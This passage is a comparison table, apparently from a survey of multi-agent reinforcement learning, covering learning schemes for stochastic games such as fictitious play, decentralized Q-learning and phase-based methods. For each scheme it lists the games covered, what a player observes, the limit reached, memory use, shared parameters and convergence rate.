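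The memory column below uses the earlier example of two players with five actions each, ten states, a million stages and M = 20. "Model" stands for the 2,750 rewards and transition probabilities that a player must also know or estimate.

| Scheme | Games covered | What a player observes besides the state | Limit | Numbers stored | What players must share | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-timescale fictitious play | Zero-sum | Opponent's actions | Stationary equilibrium | 320 + model | Step sizes | None |
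| Fictitious play with one controller throughout | Zero-sum or identical-interest | Others' actions in every state | Stationary equilibrium | 300 + model | Step sizes, discount factor | None |
| Smoothed play with shared values | Zero-sum or identical-interest, ergodic | Others' actions, own noisy rewards | Regularized stationary equilibrium, with an error proportional to β if zero-sum | 120 + model | Smoothing terms, initial values, β | None |
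| Decentralized Q-learning | Zero-sum | Own rewards | Equilibrium values, exact or approximate | 70 | Step-size and temperature schedules | None |
| Q-learning in loops with fixed values | Zero-sum | Own rewards | Approximate stationary equilibrium | 110 | Loop length and start | About ε⁻⁸ stages for a gap of ε |
| Actor with two critics | Zero-sum or identical-interest | Own rewards | Approximate stationary equilibrium | 110 | Step sizes | None |
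| Growing epochs | One controller per state, with zero-sum or identical rewards | Others' actions | Nash distribution at each distance from the end | 452,000 and rising, + model | Count of all stages | None |
| Fixed episodes | Zero-sum, identical-interest, or one controller per state with zero-sum or potential rewards | Own rewards | Near-equilibrium in episodic strategies | 1,400 | M and starting point | None |
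| Team logit learning in blocks | Identical-interest | Others' actions | Best or nearly best team values | About 300 + model | Block ends, who may revise | None |
| Phases on a common timetable | Weakly acyclic | Own rewards | Pure stationary equilibrium | 110 | Phase boundaries | None |
| Phases on separate timetables | Weakly acyclic | Own rewards | Pure stationary equilibrium with high probability | 60 | Bounds on phase lengths and step sizes | None |
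| Belief testing | Discounted, any rewards | Others' actions or signals of them | Approximate equilibrium that favours the worst-off player | About 150 + model | Phases, restarts | None |
| One-bit messages | Games with a suitable pure equilibrium | Own rewards, others' messages | Approximate equilibrium with the highest total payoff | Tally of endorsed strategies | Phases, honest messages | Logarithmic growth of lost welfare |
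| Fictitious play with restarts | Zero-sum, with one controller or separate local states | Opponent's play, own rewards | Equilibrium for the mixture of past strategies | Grows with the length of a run | Run length, restarts | Error of order 1/√K after K runs |
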